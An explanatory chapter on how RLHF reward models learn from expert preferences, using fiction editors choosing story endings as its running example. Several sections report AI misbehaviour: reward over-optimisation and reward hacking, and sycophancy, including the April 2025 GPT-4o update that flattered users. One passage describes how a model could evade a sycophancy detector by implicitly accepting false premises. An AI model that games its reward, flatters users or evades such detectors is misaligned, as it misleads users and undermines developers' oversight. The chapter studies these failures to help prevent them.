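| Weight on restraint | Weight on brevity | Predicted choice of the unexplained ending when it is shorter | The same when it is longer |
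|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.425 | 0.425 | 70% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 30% |

All three reward models have the same loss on the training data. They differ only on pairs that the data don't contain. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the size of the sample doesn't change this.

A person would guess that the editors cared about restraint. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student likes small classes, not universities that come early in the alphabet. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't include this background knowledge, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

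In practice, the division depends on how the model represents the two features. A simple model might multiply each feature by a weight and start with both weights at zero. If brevity differs by three units in each pair and restraint by one, each training step changes the brevity weight three times as much. That weight is then multiplied by a difference three times as large, so brevity accounts for nine-tenths of the 0.85. Given a longer unexplained ending and a shorter explained one, the model would predict that 66% of editors prefer the explained one. Length is easier to measure than restraint, so real models may well give brevity most of the credit too, though nobody has tested this for story endings.

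The features that researchers have found reward models favouring are mostly easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that these cues do predict the chosen response in the training data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a reward model can learn to favour a feature common among the preferred answers, such as a polite tone, even on prompts where it is irrelevant.

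Subtracting points for an unwanted feature can lead the reward model to give weight to another one instead. If unexplained endings also tend to finish on a line of dialogue, a model that can no longer rely on brevity may rely on dialogue. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases of this kind and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. In their own experiment, a penalty on length produced shorter answers that were also more overconfident.

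*Patterning in Practice* instead estimates how much each training pair contributes to the bias, reweights the pairs and retrains. This can only work if some pairs already separate the two features. If none do, the developer has to get some that do, for instance by asking a writer to lengthen some unexplained endings without explaining them. Ten such pairs are too few, because a preference rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 28 points and could be mistaken for indifference. With 100 pairs, the margin is about nine points.

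Wojtowicz and colleagues tried to give the preference model the common sense it lacked. They had a language model give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. For each dimension, they found the best-matching direction in a text-embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers. They let the preference model learn only along those directions.

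About 900 people each made 20 choices between films or between actions in a moral dilemma. The named dimensions predicted their other choices better than ten random directions did, by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas. In a harder test, the named dimensions did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most, so using named dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

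Some participants could also correct the model's guesses about the reasons for their choices. For dilemmas, this improved the predictions by 2.3 to 4.5 points, depending on the form of the correction. For films, letting people approve or delete each guess didn't improve the predictions (−0.7 points), but they still clearly preferred the description of their taste that used their corrections.

A more serious drawback for fiction is that the method discards whatever the language model can't put into words, which would include an editor's tacit standards. The dimensions covered about 15% of the variation among films and dilemmas, but only 6% among chatbot answers.

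### What pooling does to a divided field

So far the editors have shared one standard. Suppose now that they belong to two camps. Sixty per cent of them choose the unexplained ending 80% of the time, and the other 40% choose it only 20% of the time. If the developer pools their choices, the unexplained ending wins in

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

of the pairs, and restraint gets a weight of $\ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24$. Trained separately, the two camps would have given it weights of 1.39 and −1.39. The pooled model describes a mildly interested editor who doesn't exist.

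A small habit that all the editors share can then outweigh a standard that both camps feel strongly about. If all the editors favour a grand last sentence 60% of the time, perhaps because they read too quickly, that feature adds 0.41 to the score. The pooled model would score a grand, over-explained ending above a plain, restrained one, although the larger camp would strongly disagree. Pooling therefore tends to favour whatever no one strongly objects to, which is a poor way to identify good fiction.

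Some disagreements between experts don't show up in the scores. Suppose one editor ranks three endings A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores can't represent circular preferences, so the Bradley-Terry model fits these rankings best by giving all three endings the same score. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert notes that the theory behind a single score assumes preferences that are consistent in this sense and stable over time, and that human preferences are often neither.

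In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) show why better training can't solve the problem. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a system that can't tell people apart can either always give the first answer, which disappoints 49% of them every time, or alternate between the two, which disappoints everyone about half the time.

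### Fitting a reward to each rater

Their remedy is to give each rater her own weights on a shared set of features:

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ in an output and $w_{h,i}$ is how much rater $h$ values it. The developer trains the features and weights together, using only the raters' choices, each labelled with an anonymous rater code. To add a new rater, the developer freezes the features and fits only that rater's weights, which takes few examples. Raters don't have to explain their criteria or even know what they are. For the two camps of editors, one learned feature might correspond to restraint, with a weight of 1.39 for one camp and −1.39 for the other.

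Barreto and colleagues compared a reward model adapted to each new user with an ordinary one trained on all the raters' pooled choices. The raters were simulated and chose between chatbot answers using fixed weights on four qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. When most of the raters wanted similar things, the pooled model did about as well as the adapted one for two of three new users. When the raters came in pairs with opposite tastes, the pooled model's accuracy fell to chance, while the adapted model, after seeing 10 to 30 of the new user's choices, stayed about as accurate as before. With ten examples, the adapted model also matched or beat Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which had the same examples in their prompts.

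Simulated raters suit this method unusually well because they apply fixed weights consistently. Gains with real people have been smaller. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimated that 18% of the raters in one dataset, unlike most, preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. Fitting that single preference separately for each rater, using up to 16 of the rater's conversations, improved their predictions by at most 1.1%. Fitting more features might have achieved more, but they deliberately left out those that touched on politics or values.

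A related design divides the reward model into specialised parts. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) trained one with 20 parts and could describe them in words without losing much accuracy. But the parts mostly specialised by topic, such as requests for personal advice, rather than by taste.

For fiction, the main benefit of separate weights may be that the developer can see how raters' tastes divide and choose whether to train its model on one group's taste or offer both. To have that choice, it has to store the rater's code with every comparison. This takes almost no effort at the time, but the codes are hard to reconstruct later.

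### Keeping the strength of a preference

A developer that wants one reward model for everyone can at least record how divided the raters were. Nine of the dozen editors chose ending B. If the developer enters all twelve votes, B's reward lead settles at $\ln 3$, or 1.10 points. If it enters only the majority's choice, no opposing votes limit the lead, which keeps growing as long as training continues.

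Most datasets have only one vote per pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, filled the gap by having a language model, Llama 3 70B, judge each pair ten times. They turned the votes into a margin $m$, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split evenly, and added it to the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big)$$

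The chosen output needs an extra point of lead to achieve the same loss when raters are unanimous, and no extra lead when they are evenly divided.

To test the result, three people estimated how many out of ten readers would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 34 such prompts from datasets that the model had not trained on, it rose from 0.251 to 0.384. Prompts with one correct answer showed almost no change. These gains are encouraging, but with only 34 pairs, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.25 could easily be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. The ten votes also came from a single language model, and they may be unanimous about a story that editors would disagree on. Real votes from several editors on a few hundred pairs would be better evidence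 of where editors disagree.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A trained reward model gives scores without reasons. One way to find out what it rewards is to pose a short question and have it score every possible single-token answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten publicly available reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored each model's whole vocabulary, which ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

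One model gave its highest score to the answer "LOVE", and another from the same developer gave its highest to "freedom". The first model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the second's were mostly fragments of computer code. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, although a word's frequency has little to do with how great a thing it names.

Some of the low scores were disturbing. The second model scored "Homosexuals" close to the bottom. The researchers also compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 people had ranked thousands of things and concepts in pairs. People placed "Black people" at around 200th, while the models placed it at around 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models marked down the names of minority groups because those names appeared mainly in hateful answers,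 which raters rightly rejected. If so, the models made the same kind of mistake as confusing restraint with brevity, but the consequences are worse here.

The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the website's and 0.55 with one another's. The first figure is hard to interpret because the website's users saw pictures and are not a representative sample. The second shows that reward models with similarly good benchmark results are not interchangeable.

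Reward models differ partly because of the language models they are built on, whoever the raters are. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. The language models already differed in this way before any preference training, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained new reward models from both on the same data with the same settings. An editor's choices therefore adjust preferences the model already has, and those earlier preferences may still determine the outcome where her choices leave a question open.

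A developer can use the method to audit a dataset by training two reward models from the same base, one on its editors' pairs and one on pairs from ordinary users. It then has both models score one-word answers to the same questions about fiction and compares the lists. Since the base is the same, consistent differences should come from the data. The comparison could show, for example, that the editors' choices lowered the score of "forgiveness" because so many of the endings they rejected contained the word. It can't show much about structure, because qualities such as restraint in an ending can't be judged from a single word.

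### Regressing the scores on labelled features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied 160,800 pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer for 19 features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were possible side effects, such as eloquence or a positive tone. They then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to a reward model's score before and after it was trained on the dataset.

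Before training on the dataset, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points, and afterwards it raised the score by 2.09. Training therefore mostly had the intended effect, though eloquence still raised the score by 0.81 points, down from 1.40.

The trained model disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs. Some disagreement is unavoidable. When editors choose the unexplained ending 70% of the time, even a perfect model of their taste will disagree with 30% of the recorded choices. Revel and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the model had agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it had disagreed both times. They conclude that many of the human labels were noisy or the answers were too similar to separate. Another possible explanation is that the two language models share a bias that the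 raters don't have.

To audit the boat-story data this way, the developer would list the features it wants to reward, such as restraint, and those it fears rewarding, such as brevity or a grand last sentence. A model would label the endings, an editor would check a sample of the labels, and the regression would show how strongly each feature predicts which ending was preferred. But neither the regression nor the reward model can separate the effects of features that always occur together. Revel and colleagues removed features that the others predicted too closely, so an audit that followed their procedure might drop restraint from the list without showing whether restraint or a feature that accompanies it explained the preferences.

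Rewriting avoids this problem. Revel and colleagues had another model change the tone of 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and it was more likely to switch to the rejected answer when the preferred one had become less cheerful. For the endings, the developer could have a writer lengthen ending B without adding an explanation. If its score drops sharply, the reward model has probably learned to reward brevity.

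### Extracting features from the preference data

Both methods analyse a reward model, and the regression finds only features that someone thought to list. Movva and colleagues instead learn the features from the preference data. They convert each answer to a text embedding and subtract one embedding in each pair from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct that difference using only a few of 32 features. A language model then describes each feature based on pairs in which it is strong. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held equal.

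Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. Jokes raised the chance of winning in the Reddit dataset but lowered it in Anthropic's, so a developer who mixes the two is combining opposite preferences, perhaps without knowing it. In a fourth dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered the chance of winning by 34 points, although most of the raters were politically in the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on these comparisons might penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

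Some raters wrote down their reasons, and these matched at least one of the roughly four features active in the pair in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random. Stated reasons are therefore informative but incomplete, which roughly fits Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell.

The features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Converting the texts to embeddings caused most of the remaining shortfall, before anyone tried to put the features into words, so the shortfall is not a measure of tacit judgement.

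The first steps need no ratings, so a developer can run them before paying an editor. If the pairs never differ in restraint, the reward model can't learn it from her choices, and if restraint and brevity always appear as one feature, the developer needs different pairs. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a similar automatic search for simpler cues. On a public set of preference pairs, the search found length and formatting effects that nobody had specified in advance.

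After collecting ratings, the developer can trace a suspicious feature back to particular pairs. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which raters had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Training a reward model on the corrected data raised its accuracy on a set of safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%. The model's other abilities did not measurably decline.

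They could reverse those labels because they had a standard of safety that didn't depend on the raters. With fiction, the editors' choices are the standard, so a surprising feature may be either a bad habit or a good judgement that nobody had noticed. The developer could show the editor a dozen pairs where the feature decided her choice and ask whether she would choose the same way again. She should see the whole story each time. Movva and colleagues found that leaving out the prompt didn't hurt their predictions for chatbot answers, but the last line of ending B means little to someone who hasn't read the rest of the story.

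## Optimising the model against the learned reward

Once the reward model is trained, the developer can start RLHF, which can turn a mild preference among the editors into something the model does nearly every time.

### The objective and its solution

A model trained for high scores alone can drift into text that no editor would accept. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the expected reward:

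$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $r$ is the reward. KL, the divergence between the two models, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as the trained model concentrates on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

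If training could assign any probabilities at all, the best ones would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each output's reference probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. An ending the reference model would almost never write therefore starts at a great disadvantage, however much an editor would like it.

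Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same target but needs no separate reward model. If we solve the equation above for the reward, we get $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every output to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels. The developer can put what remains into the reward model's loss in place of the scores, and train the language model directly on the editors' pairs:

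$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

### From a 70% preference to a habit

Suppose the reference model writes explained and unexplained endings equally often, and the reward model scores unexplained endings 0.85 points higher, the gap that results when raters prefer them 70% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds of an unexplained ending become $e^{0.85}$, or 2.3 to 1, so the optimised model leaves 70% of its endings unexplained, matching the raters' preference. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten and the odds become about 4,800 to 1.

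This follows from the objective. Going from 70% to nearly 100% raises the average reward by about a quarter of a point and the divergence by 0.61. With $\beta$ at 1, the penalty therefore grows by more than the reward, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 it grows by only 0.06.

Weaker preferences grow in the same way. The table adds two from the earlier example of the editors, in which some disliked explanation and others liked it, but all slightly favoured a grand last sentence.

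| Preference | Raters who choose it | Outputs with β at 1 | Outputs with β at 0.5 | Outputs with β at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (editors share a standard) | 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| A grand last sentence | 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| No explanation (two camps pooled) | 56% | 56% | 62% | 92% |

Suppose the divided editors' model can write either a plain, unexplained ending or a grand, over-explained one. It would write the grand one 54% of the time with $\beta$ at 1 and 84% with $\beta$ at 0.1, although most of the editors strongly dislike explanation.

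These figures describe the theoretical optimum, and actual training stops short of it. The algorithm changes the model in small steps, each step affects many prompts at once, and the developer ends the run after a limited time. The calculation gives the direction of the change and the point it tends towards, but it doesn't predict how often a finished model will behave in a given way.

### When scores rise and the writing gets worse

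The example so far assumes that the reward model is right about what the editors chose. Suppose instead that the editors chose endings for their restraint, but the reward model learned mostly to reward short ones. At first this does little harm, because shorter endings usually explain less. As optimisation continues, the endings shrink to a single line, and later the stories stop in the middle of a scene. Their scores keep rising because the editors never compared endings that short, so the data doesn't show where shorter stops being better.

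This is over-optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned reward that may go on increasing while people's true preference for the outputs levels off or falls. (Scores based on written criteria can go wrong in the same way.)

Tracking it with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's choices and optimised against the second one. The gold score rose with the square root of the divergence and then declined, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result. In best-of-n sampling, the simplest kind of optimisation, a developer draws $n$ outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a curve of this form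 for it:

$$R_{\text{gold}} = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{\text{KL}} - d_2\,\text{KL}$$

where the $d$s are constants fitted to the results. The square root grows quickly at first and then slows, while the subtracted term grows steadily. The gold score peaks when $\sqrt{\text{KL}} = d_1/(2d_2)$, and by four times the divergence at the peak, the entire gain has gone.

A developer with real editors has no gold score to plot. It also can't predict how much a few thousand of their comparisons will help, because Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Switching to DPO doesn't remove the problem, because its results rise and fall in the same way even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. The decline can begin during the first pass through the data.

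### Why the stories become alike

When two endings are equally good, editors may also slightly favour the more familiar one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and argue that it is a basic cause of models trained on preferences producing a narrow range of outputs.

The researchers tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters had scored each answer for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then used two pretrained models to measure how predictable each answer was. The more predictable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness score. Its odds of scoring higher rose by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the model, for each standard deviation of difference in predictability. In a second check on four preference datasets, five pretrained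 models gave the preferred text the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, though one of those datasets recorded GPT-4's choices rather than people's.

Predictable answers may also be better. A clear, well-organised reply is easier to predict than a muddled one with the same correct facts, and matching the pairs on correctness doesn't remove that difference. Some of what Zhang and colleagues call bias may therefore be sound judgement.

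To explain how the bias reduces variety, they write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for familiarity, $r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting this into the solution of the RLHF objective gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, so the optimised model would write one of two equally good endings a hundred times as often as the other if the reference model wrote it ten times as often. The effect is greatest when many outputs are about equally good, as with jokes and stories, because familiarity then determines which ones become more likely.

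The measured bias looks too weak to reduce variety much at ordinary settings. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 and 0.65 using the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole text. For an ending of 200 tokens, 0.57 per token equals about 0.003 on the whole-text scale. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03, which would barely affect variety. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it is 1.29, which might have a noticeable effect. The paper gives good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but it doesn't establish how much of the lost variety that preference explains.

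The loss of variety can be large. Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released versions from several stages of training. *Verbalized Sampling* measures variety by how much the embeddings of a model's responses to one prompt differ. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu model's score fell from 22.5% before post-training to 5.3% after DPO. Some of this drop came during SFT, before DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the dataset.

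Repetitive training examples can also make a model's writing repetitive. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A developer who notices such a pattern should search the training data before attributing it to the raters.

Much of the variety is still available from the trained model. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of it by asking for five jokes or poems with their probabilities instead of just one. For poems, this raised the diversity score, averaged over a range of models, from 11.4 to 21.9. Asking for five poems without probabilities raised it to 18.3, so most of the gain came from asking for several at once. For jokes, the score was 30.0 when asking for one, 58.8 when asking for five without probabilities, and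 62.5 when asking for five with them.

People who compared pairs of stories did see a benefit from the probabilities. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, they gave an average of 2.74 to stories requested singly, 2.76 to those from a plain list and 3.06 to those from a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no advantage over simply asking for all the answers at once, but its published comparison included simple questions with many valid answers, which are a long way from fiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not a writer, judged the quality of the creative work in *Verbalized Sampling*. (Post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely moves its taste as a judge, according to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026).)

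### Overused words

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) asked whether raters' preferences also explain why models overuse words such as "delve". They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One version was only pretrained, while Meta had trained the other further, including with DPO. The further-trained version used "underscore" 29 times as often as the pretrained one and "firstly" about 50 times as often. "Nuanced" increased the most, by a factor of 84, but that ratio is unreliable because the pretrained version used the word only once or twice in about two million words.

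The further-trained Llama used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained one, and 813 of them were also more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Something in Meta's later training therefore changed the model's vocabulary, but the raters weren't necessarily the cause, because Meta's SFT examples could have contained the same words.

Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment. They had Llama write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts and selected 30 pairs of nearly equal length, in which one abstract had many of the overused words and the other had few. They left out versions containing the most notorious words, which readers might have recognised as signs of AI. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded people who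 failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

A preference that small could still matter, since with $\beta$ at 0.1 it would grow to 72%, but the evidence for it is thin. The main significance test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and pairs, but Juzek and Ward report a test of whether the preference rate differed from zero, when the question was whether it differed from 50%. Allowing for the margin of error, their numbers put the rate between about 49% and 55%, so there may have been no overall preference.

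The results for "nuanced" also fit their explanation poorly. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest the word may have stood out. Meta's raters might have reacted differently if they had not yet learned to associate it with AI, but nobody has tested this.

A clearer case of a reward changing a model's vocabulary came in 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explained why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Gizmodo reported that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to PC Gamer, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem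 that didn't.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Its rate of goblin mentions was nearly 80 times that of other responses. The habit also spread to responses outside that personality, where the reward had never applied. This is better evidence about faulty rewards than about raters' taste, but a developer who trains a model on fiction editors' choices should still check whether the model's emails and summaries have changed as well as its stories.

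### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it completely on 28 April. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. It gave the details a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

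The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would choose the frank one by about 150 to 1. If the developer adds a user reward that gives flattery 0.8 points, the flattering answer leads by 0.3 points, and the model would choose it by about 20 to 1.

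Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though neither account gives the figures. But some expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time with each new model before its release, indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

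OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' subjective concerns alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

The testers' reaction is a plausible example of tacit judgement, since they sensed a fault without identifying it. One case can't show how reliable such reactions are, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out well. The user data has a clearer weakness, because people who enjoy an agreeable answer may give it a thumbs-up and may also prefer the more agreeable model in an A/B test. The preference that distorted the training could therefore also make the test results look good.

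Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, at the theoretical optimum, a model agrees with a user's false belief more often than the reference model does exactly when the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can meet this condition even if agreeing answers have a lower average score.

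For example, suppose the reference model agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user otherwise. Every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 2. Agreeing answers therefore score much lower on average. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimised model agrees only 38% of the time, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 it agrees more than 99.9% of the time. A developer that tested this reward only with $\beta$ at 1 would conclude that it discouraged sycophancy.

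Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. In best-of-n sampling, larger values of $n$ produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others.

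They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because she may hold any misconception it contains. Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT always come from the person who wrote the prompt. If the conjecture is right, a novelist's ratings of a model's comments on her own draft would be poor training data, and another novelist should rate the comments instead.

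### What a developer can adjust

Raising $\beta$ is the simplest way to weaken an unwanted habit, but it weakens good ones too. In the table above, raising it from 0.1 to 1 cuts the share of endings with a grand last sentence from 98% to 60%, and restraint from nearly 100% to 70%. The model will also keep more of the reference model's faults, such as its clichés.

Outputs still need to be checked even when divergence is kept within a fixed limit. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared ordinary RLHF with a version without a reference model. In ordinary RLHF with a well-tuned penalty, divergence rose at first and then grew only slowly, and training remained stable. Without the reference model, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at a level of divergence where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not collapse.

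Early stopping requires the developer to save copies of the model during training. An editor can compare stories from these copies without knowing which copy wrote each one, and the developer keeps the copy whose stories the editor likes best, even if later copies have higher rewards. The developer should keep these comparisons out of the training data so that they remain an independent check.

Over-optimised outputs can also help repair the reward model. If the model has begun to stop its stories mid-scene, the editor will prefer longer endings that are still restrained. Her choices then separate restraint from brevity, which the original pairs could not do. For a similar reason, Lambert recommends collecting comparisons on outputs from the current family of models, and notes that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)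 cites an analysis by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining on updated feedback slowed over-optimisation, though the gains shrank with each round.

If the stories are good but too similar, the developer can reward variety directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods. DivPO favours good but rare responses when it selects the training pairs, a method by Chung and colleagues gives more weight to unusual answers, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. These methods still need a sound measure of quality, because a reward for variety alone would also favour random text.

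Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. To apply this penalty, a developer would need a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs. Optimisation could exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the reward model's. For instance, the model could learn to give answers that sound neutral but implicitly accept the user's premise.

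Each failure has its own sign:

| Failure | Sign | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Reward rises while editors stop preferring the newer copies | Return to an earlier copy and collect new comparisons |
| Lost variety | Repeated requests for a story bring back the same names, settings and endings | Raise β or reward variety |
| Overused words | The model uses a word far more often than the reference model does on the same prompts | Look for the word in the training examples and in what the reward favours |
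| Sycophancy | The model's opinion of a story changes when the user says she wrote it or likes it | Penalise unwarranted agreement and have other people rate the answers |

Automatic measurements can give an earlier warning of lost variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking the entropy of the responses (how unpredictable they are), the share of word sequences that are unique, and the spread of the rewards. If all three fall together, the outputs are collapsing towards a few patterns. The developer can easily run these checks and the word counts on every saved copy, leaving the editor's time for judging whether the stories are still getting better.

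## Writing expert judgement down as rubrics

An editor can read a model's stories now and then, but training requires a score for every one. A developer can train a reward model to supply the scores, or ask the editor to write her standards down as a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an output. A model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person, then applies the rubric.

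Physicians wrote rubrics of this kind for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Each conversation has its own criteria, and a model judge checks the answer against them. For the boat story, the fiction editor might write this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The ending leaves the characters' feelings unexplained | 4 |
| The last line depends on a detail from earlier in the story | 3 |
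| The sentences read smoothly aloud | 2 |
| The ending contains a stock phrase | −2 |

Ending B earns all nine available points. Ending A earns two, for its smooth sentences.

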